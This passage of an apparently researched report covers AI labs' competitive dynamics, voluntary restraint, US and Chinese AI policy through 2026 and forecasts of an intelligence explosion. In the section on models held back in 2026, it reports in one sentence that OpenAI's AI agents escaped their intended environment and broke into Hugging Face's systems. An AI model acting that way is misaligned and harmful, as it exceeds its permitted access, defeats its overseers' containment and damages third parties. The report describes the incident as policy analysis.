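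Even with these biases, the spread in scores shows that competition does not force every company down to the same level, unlike in Polborn's model. xAI competes with Anthropic for many of the same customers and engineers, yet it scored two points lower. The companies furthest behind in the market also tend to have the lowest grades. The 2013 race model would predict this, but smaller companies may simply have less money to spend on safety.

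### Models held back in 2026

Some companies did hold back valuable products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Instead of putting it on general sale, the company gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up income from wider sales of its most capable model, but it also saved computing power, which large models use heavily, so the net cost is hard to estimate from outside.

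OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of cybersecurity risks, then released it on September 3, less than four weeks after Axios reported the delay. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia greeted Astra by talking about the arrival of AGI. The delay lost OpenAI some sales but apparently did not weaken its competitive position. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development in August, but only after an accident in which its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause was a bigger sacrifice than the delay because it slowed research as well as sales.

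The US government prompted other limits that summer, so they are not evidence of voluntary restraint. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the government's directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its request that OpenAI restrict the preview of GPT-5.6.

The cases in which companies voluntarily held back a model are evidence against the claim that competition leaves no company able to wait. They are weaker evidence about a race to superintelligence, because a company can still use a model for its own research while withholding it from customers. Customers, courts and governments would also quickly blame the developer for cyberattacks carried out with its model, so ordinary commercial caution may explain much of the restraint.

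The frameworks explain less of this restraint. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity in its framework, and the Astra delay is consistent with that. But Anthropic had removed its references to cyber operations from its policy in February, as Williams and Freund note. Two months later it restricted Mythos Preview because of that same danger, which shows that a company can be more cautious than its written promises require, as well as less.

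### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also make developers safer. In his account, a careful company at the frontier publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, shows that responsible practices are affordable, and gives the public better information about the risks. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

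Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. AI researchers are in a better position than most customers to judge whether a model is safe, and they are hard to replace.

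There is good evidence that companies copy each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. Anthropic says that some companies have built filters like its own against biological weapons. It also says that the principles behind the frameworks informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

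It is harder to show that competition for staff caused the copying. Anthropic based its 2023 policy on work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an outside group that tests models, and on proposals that governments were already making. Its rivals could have responded to the same people. Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread through hiring or say how often it happened. The index gives his account mixed support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which recruit from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic, have the next-best grades, and the Chinese companies, which mostly hire elsewhere, do much worse. But xAI, which also recruits from that pool, received a failing grade.

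The hiring mechanism also has a limit, because a rival will copy a practice only if that costs less than losing the recruits. Suppose a company expects to lose ten researchers, each worth $10 million to it, unless it starts publishing safety reports. It would spend $5 million on the reports to avoid that $100 million loss, but it would not accept a six-month delay that costs $2 billion in sales. Events so far fit this pattern, as companies have copied documents, tests and filters, while the expensive promises to pause have become weaker.

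Companies can copy each other's weaker commitments as easily as their stronger ones. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, OpenAI added its own six months later, and by mid-2026 all four leading American companies had weakened their promises to pause. This order doesn't prove that one change caused the next, since all four companies faced the same competition. But if Anthropic's example is as influential as Amodei believes, its decision in February 2026 probably made it easier for others to promise less.

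Amodei concedes that a race to the top works better when the careful company is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly and has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Whether competing for the lead was worthwhile depends on how much safer Anthropic made its rivals and how much sooner it caused dangerous models to arrive, and nobody has measured either. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument for staying ahead, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015 with Google in mind.

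## 2023 to August 2026: how governments came to treat AI as a race to win

A law that binds every AI laboratory can remove much of the competitive pressure between them, because a company that tests for longer doesn't fall behind rivals that must do the same. In 2023 the US government took small steps towards such rules. By 2025 it had declared that AI was a race and that regulation got in the way of winning it. But in the summer of 2026 it began holding back frontier models.

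### From shared risks to American dominance

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, writing that realising the technology's benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks". Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government and hand over their safety test results, but the order gave officials no power to block a release. Biden also sought to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

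Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In a joint declaration, which both the United States and China signed, they warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their stated aim was "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern". They agreed to research and further meetings but set no limits on development.

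Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". At the Paris summit the next month, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, signed a closing statement in favour of AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" because security risks and economic disruption got too little attention there, but the first recommendation in the same statement was that democracies must lead in AI.

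That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opened with the claim that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". Officials proposed to remove regulations, speed up data-centre construction and discourage states from passing AI laws. They also planned to test frontier models for national-security risks and to fund research on controlling them. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* compared the government's approach to the space race, with a single finish line and winner.

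The stated aims changed more than the rules did, because Biden's order had required little beyond reporting. Four pressures could explain the change: fear of China, reliance on AI investment for economic growth, money from companies that want lighter rules, and the difficulty of acting against harms that are uncertain and may come after the next election. These pressures usually favor the same policies, so the most useful evidence comes from occasions when they conflicted.

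### How China entered the argument

American technology companies have cited competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that year that restrictions in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2017, Altman had warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, citing it as a reason for data centres, government purchases and looser copyright rules.

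The companies' interest in the argument doesn't make it false. An American slowdown would give China the lead only if China is trying to build the same kind of AI, is close behind, and can keep going while American laboratories wait.

In January 2025, many people in Washington decided that China was close behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on the same day that Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's comparable model and cost far less to use. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1's release showed that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order,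 so DeepSeek gave officials a new justification for a decision they had already made.

Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, that people were overreacting to DeepSeek. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek had matched models that were six months to a year old. At that rate, anyone should have been able to match a nine-month-old model for roughly a third of its cost. He thought the real news was that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models near the frontier.

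He also drew a policy conclusion opposite to Sacks's. He argued that if a few tens of thousands of chips had been enough for R1, the United States needed to stop Chinese companies from getting millions. Biden had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, to meet the rules. Officials extended the rules to cover it a year later.

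Amodei argued that these export controls could give the United States a large enough lead to make time for safety. With a two-year lead, he reasoned, it could spend six months making its systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither could wait without falling behind. He called the claim that China would overtake a country that slowed itself down "absolutely correct", and said that one law can bind all American companies but not both the US and China. His company also benefits when a foreign competitor can't buy chips, so his support for the controls is weak evidence of his motives.

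### How close China is, and what it wants

China is well behind the United States in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers one site in each country, so it doesn't give the ratio between their national totals, but it suggests that China would struggle to win a contest decided by the largest training runs.

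DeepSeek showed that Chinese models can be closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. One reason is that knowledge spreads. In a Lawfare critique of the race metaphor, two legal scholars argue that others quickly copy AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If so, a leader that slowed down would give its followers less to copy. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is eight months behind the Americans, who then pause for six months. If the laboratory can keep its full pace during the pause, it ends up two months behind. If half its progress depends on learning from American models, it closes only three months of the gap and ends up five months behind.

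China's published plans give a mixed picture of its goals. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. But the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is about spreading AI through industry and public services. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and, as Transformer observes, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

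China also regulates AI before release. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The review is largely about political content rather than catastrophic risks, but it suggests that Beijing will accept some delay.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." He thinks the belief that it is could make itself true in four steps:

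1. American officials become convinced that China is racing to build AGI.
2. They loosen rules at home, restrict China's chips and announce that they want dominance.
3. Chinese officials see a threat, and those who favour safeguards lose influence.
4. China starts to race in self-defence.

Ample evidence shows that American officials held the belief and acted on it, but evidence of the Chinese reaction is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Nothing public shows that Beijing has since begun a crash programme. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as such a programme would require.

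The absence of a public AGI plan does not prove restraint, though. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, and a government that wants AI mainly for factories could still end up with superintelligence if its companies build it. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), however, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable rather than less.

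Chip sales to China are a good test of how seriously Washington takes the race, because rivalry with China conflicts with American companies' profits. Biden accepted that these companies would lose sales in order to slow China down. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and that December he approved sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25%. This suggests that his administration did not expect AGI to decide the balance of power, since it would then have been unlikely to sell China the chips to build it.

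Trump's advisers gave a reason for the difference. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology instead of China's. A company can win customers back after a delay, so a contest for customers gives little reason to take catastrophic risks. A race to AGI might give more reason to take them, but officials in the second Trump administration disagreed about whether AGI was near.

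### Growth and investment

A government that relies on AI spending for growth has a reason to avoid anything that might interrupt that spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output but accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% figure exaggerates this dependence, because much of the equipment was imported and other industries would have grown faster had they not competed with AI for money and electricity. Even so, a president who saw those figures would be reluctant to slow the industry down.

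In his executive order of June 2026, Trump credited his administration with unleashing "economic investment in AI by slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers. The order shows that he wanted credit for the boom, but not that the economy determined his policy. Ten days later, concern for investment did not stop his government from abruptly forcing a company to shut off products with hundreds of millions of users.

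Voters supported the spending less than politicians did. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the November 2026 elections. A data centre's benefits are spread across the economy, while its neighbours worry about their electricity bills.

### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief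 executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit affiliated with Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the June primary. Groups supporting him spent $15 million to $19 million, depending on which groups are counted. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same regulation.

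The networks became more cautious after that. By Sledge's count, they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

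Stan reports that AI groups spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, and that most of the Republicans either side supported in close races lost. Chow (2026) also describes the industry's groups as struggling to turn spending into victories in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

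Election results don't fully measure influence, however. A donor to a candidate in a safe seat isn't trying to change who wins, but may get a hearing afterwards. A legislator who saw what Bores went through may also decide not to take up AI regulation.

Access to government matters too, and both sides have had it. Several Biden officials who designed the chip controls had worked at think tanks with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and the main funder of Transformer. Trump appointed Sacks, an investor in several AI companies, and Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Each administration's policy resembled the views of the people around it, although presidents also choose advisers who already agree with them.

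### Harms that come after the election

A politician who slows AI down immediately loses investment or angers donors. If the policy prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster, and if the danger was years away, a successor gets the benefit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says most policymakers were hard to persuade to do anything in 2023 and 2024 because AI looked to them like another consumer app.

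Officials changed their minds when they saw a harm for themselves. After Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026, the administration that had abolished Biden's reporting rules began to discuss checking models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. China was still a rival, the economy still needed investment and the industry was still spending money on elections. But the danger had become immediate, and officials could expect blame if hackers used such a model against a bank or a hospital.

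Their response covered only cyberattacks. The June order required a benchmark for models' ability to carry them out, but nothing equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control. This is consistent with politicians reacting to harms once they are visible, which is worrying for anyone who thinks the worst harms from superintelligence would arrive without a visible warning first.

### Laws that passed anyway

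Politics has also led to limits on AI companies. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Developers of the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers and order a model off the market. The EU has also felt competitive pressure, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring.

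California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

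These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, but they wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Lawmakers found it much easier to require disclosure than delay. SB 53, for example, lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

Washington resisted even disclosure laws. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that members of both parties had drafted a bill to override some state laws temporarily.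 The China argument therefore persuaded the White House but almost no one in the Senate, where many members did not want to strip their own states of power.

### The summer of 2026

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on May 21, 2026, but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports Trump's concern that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer gave it to other partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 allows 30 days. This is one of the clearest cases of concern about competition shortening a safety review, although it's impossible to separate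 the effect of concern about China from that of lobbying, since the lobbyists were also talking about China.

The signed order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the stated aim "to promote AI innovation and security". It works as follows:

- Officials create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
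- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may volunteer to give the government early access to those models and to choose, together with officials, which other organisations get them next.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

On June 12, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The directive covered even those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, the company shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official confirmed the directive had come from the Commerce Department, which used its power over exports.

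Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

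OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE (2026), a risk-consulting firm, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and warns that these restrictions could help Chinese competitors. Officials approved a wider release on July 8.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. Participation is officially voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

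The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis from that October, notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Secrecy matters because a laboratory can't be confident that a hidden rule will make its rivals wait too.

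It also makes the government's motive harder to judge. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the withdrawal may have been a way to hurt Anthropic. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. But retaliation may still partly explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI only a request.

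Whatever its motive, the government delayed leading models from two American companies without a new law or an agreement with Beijing, even as it insisted that the country was in a race with China. Restraint was still politically possible despite the rivalry, at least for a few weeks and in response to a danger that officials could already see.

### Binding rules and the companies that want them

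Amodei wants Congress to replace such improvised decisions with a law. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need Federal Aviation Administration approval before they can carry passengers. Independent testers would examine every model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers, and the government could block a release if the results were bad enough. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly. The law would need safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

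| Measure | Dangers covered | What developers must do | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | National security, health and safety | Report large training runs and test results | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious risks from the largest models | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | No |
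| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Nothing; early access is voluntary | Not on paper |
| Amodei's proposal | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Pass outside tests, secure models, report incidents | Yes |

Amodei had been cautious about SB 1047 two years earlier. He explains that detailed rules written before the dangers were clear would probably have targeted the wrong things. He cites Anthropic's own safety policy, where a fixed list of requirements could lead staff to spend 95% of their effort on items that turned out to matter little. He argues that by 2026 the dangers were clear enough to regulate, and that even stricter measures may be necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

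Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. AEI, a conservative think tank, argues more generally that licensing tends to become a barrier that protects established companies. If the required tests cost $20 million per model, for example, they would take up 0.2% of a $10 billion development budget but 4% of a $500 million one. Large companies can also afford more lawyers and know the regulators better. A threshold based on computing power exempts small start-ups but doesn't help a mid-sized company trying to catch up with the leaders.

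The rule would also hurt Anthropic, because a company with one of the most capable models is among the first to face a block. Anthropic had just lost two products for 19 days and still supported giving the government that power. This makes its position more credible than a general call for regulation, though the rule could serve its market share as well as its safety goals. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by funding the tests with a levy on revenue, so that smaller competitors paid less.

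The proposal has a larger gap on superintelligence. If outside testers found that a model could automate AI research, the government could keep it from customers, but the company could still use it to build the next model. A rule to slow the race would also have to cover how companies use their models internally.

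## 2023 to 2025: forecasts of an intelligence explosion and of gradual change

How much a company gains by using its best model to build the next one depends on how much the model speeds up research. Good, Bostrom and Christiano had argued about the size of that speedup with almost no data, and from 2023 forecasters tried to estimate it. Some concluded that AI could soon compress years of progress into months, while others expected AI to change the economy over decades, much as electricity did.

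### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to get from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, measured the distance in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The estimate has four steps:

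1. Training AI that can do all the tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them. This is a guess, and Davidson thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.
2. If nobody used AI to speed up the work, bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms would together multiply effective compute by about three a year. Crossing the gap would take eight years.
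3. A more detailed model with extra bottlenecks raises this to 12 years, but help from AI that can already do part of the research cuts it to five.
4. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

In most of the fastest runs, human-level AI is fairly easy to build, so the gap is small and a developer can cross most of it by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. A developer that fears being overtaken has more reason to do so. Davidson also thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

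Davidson's model leaves out delays in adoption, which are often the slowest part of technological change. In the model, AI could readily automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations could manage it within a year of making it a priority. They might not make it a priority, so the takeoff could end while most people were still doing their old jobs.

### The returns to research

In Davidson's model, budgets grow and chips improve along with software. But chip factories take years to build, while a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost at once. Researchers therefore began to ask whether software improvements alone could drive an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

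The answer depends largely on the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. (Two hundred people working for a year make twice the cumulative effort of one hundred.) Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let the first doubling take six months, and let *r* be 2:

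1. Doubling the cumulative effort doubles efficiency twice, so a single doubling of efficiency requires 1.41 times the cumulative effort (the square root of 2).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do that work.
4. The next doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 71%, as long as the last.

The doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, then 3, then 2.1. Their total never exceeds about 20 months, however many there are, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite by then. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much work as the last from only twice as many researchers, so it takes about 35% longer. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

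| Number of doublings | Months needed if *r* = 2 | If *r* = 1 | If *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 17 | 30 | 59 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 321 |

Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. The example also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a day. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think the researchers would get in each other's way and wait for computing power. In their middle case, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. The value of *r* therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. With *r* still at 2, each doubling in this case takes 90% as long as the last, and the series takes five years to finish instead of 20 months.

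### Attempts to measure r

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
| Epoch AI | The whole US economy | 0.25 | Earlier estimate of 0.32 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 90% ranges between 0.38 and 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

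The chess figure comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and rests on the best data. Developers of the chess program Stockfish record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they ran, so researchers can compare effort with results over time. For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years. Its central estimates for those were above 1, but none was statistically significantly different from 1.

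Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated research effort from the number of published papers. Language models were the only case in which the whole 90% range for *r* was above 1. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and language models depend on a technique that came largely from image recognition. Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, this gives an *r* just below 1, but it leaves out what OpenAI learned from outsiders.

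Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper.
- They raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run.
- They lowered it to 3, because the computing power for experiments would stop growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware.
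- They lowered it to 1.2, because software gets harder to improve as it approaches its limits.

Each adjustment is reasonable, but the result depends on all of them. Without either of the two increases, the final figure would be below 1 and progress would slow down after full automation. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

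### How large the explosion might be

Whatever the value of *r*, progress would jump when AI first took over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. They estimate that software would then improve 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. They give about a 60% chance that software gains would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten.

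The 60% estimate depends less on *r* than it may seem. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress and computing power the other half. An eightfold jump therefore brings eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of total progress, even if *r* is exactly 1 and progress speeds up no further. Ten years of progress in one year would require progress to keep accelerating and software to be far from its limits.

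*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates faster progress, using averages of Ho and Whitfill's figures. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But the averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies that pace by 2.6, while most modellers expect it to less than double. With the same *r* and Davidson and Houlden's 23%, the tenfold increase would take about six years.

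Google DeepMind researchers wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the returns might be high enough for explosive growth and that developers should prepare for it. They also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching people at every task.

### Experiments, people and waiting

Ege Erdil, who had worked on Epoch AI's estimates of *r*, became one of the best-known sceptics. He and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI would create most of its economic value by doing ordinary work. They doubted that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas Davidson and Houlden expected at least several tenfold gains.

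The main reason for doubt is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI noted that software and hardware had historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets people try algorithms they couldn't run before. If so, a million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if about two-thirds of the research effort comes from computing power and only the labour grows, *r* falls by a factor of three, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

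In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out whether laboratories can replace computing power with labour. They collected data on wages, staff numbers and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. If it is well above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce computing power with more thinking. If it is near zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

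Two models of the same data led to opposite conclusions. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories had bought far more computing power per employee. If any computation is useful for research, laboratories appear to have substituted computing power for labor, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages because those runs grew quickly. Laboratories kept paying for the experiments anyway, which implies an elasticity of about zero.

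Both answers are uncertain because the data consist of 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant over time, and the pessimistic answer depends heavily on it.

Those who expect an explosion reply that a larger and better workforce would waste less computing power. It could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and learn more from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts what happens at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand small tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate this way for some purposes, but they don't know how far it works at the frontier. The *AI 2027* team asked AI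 researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing power. The answer was about 40%, which suggests that computing power matters but is not the only constraint.

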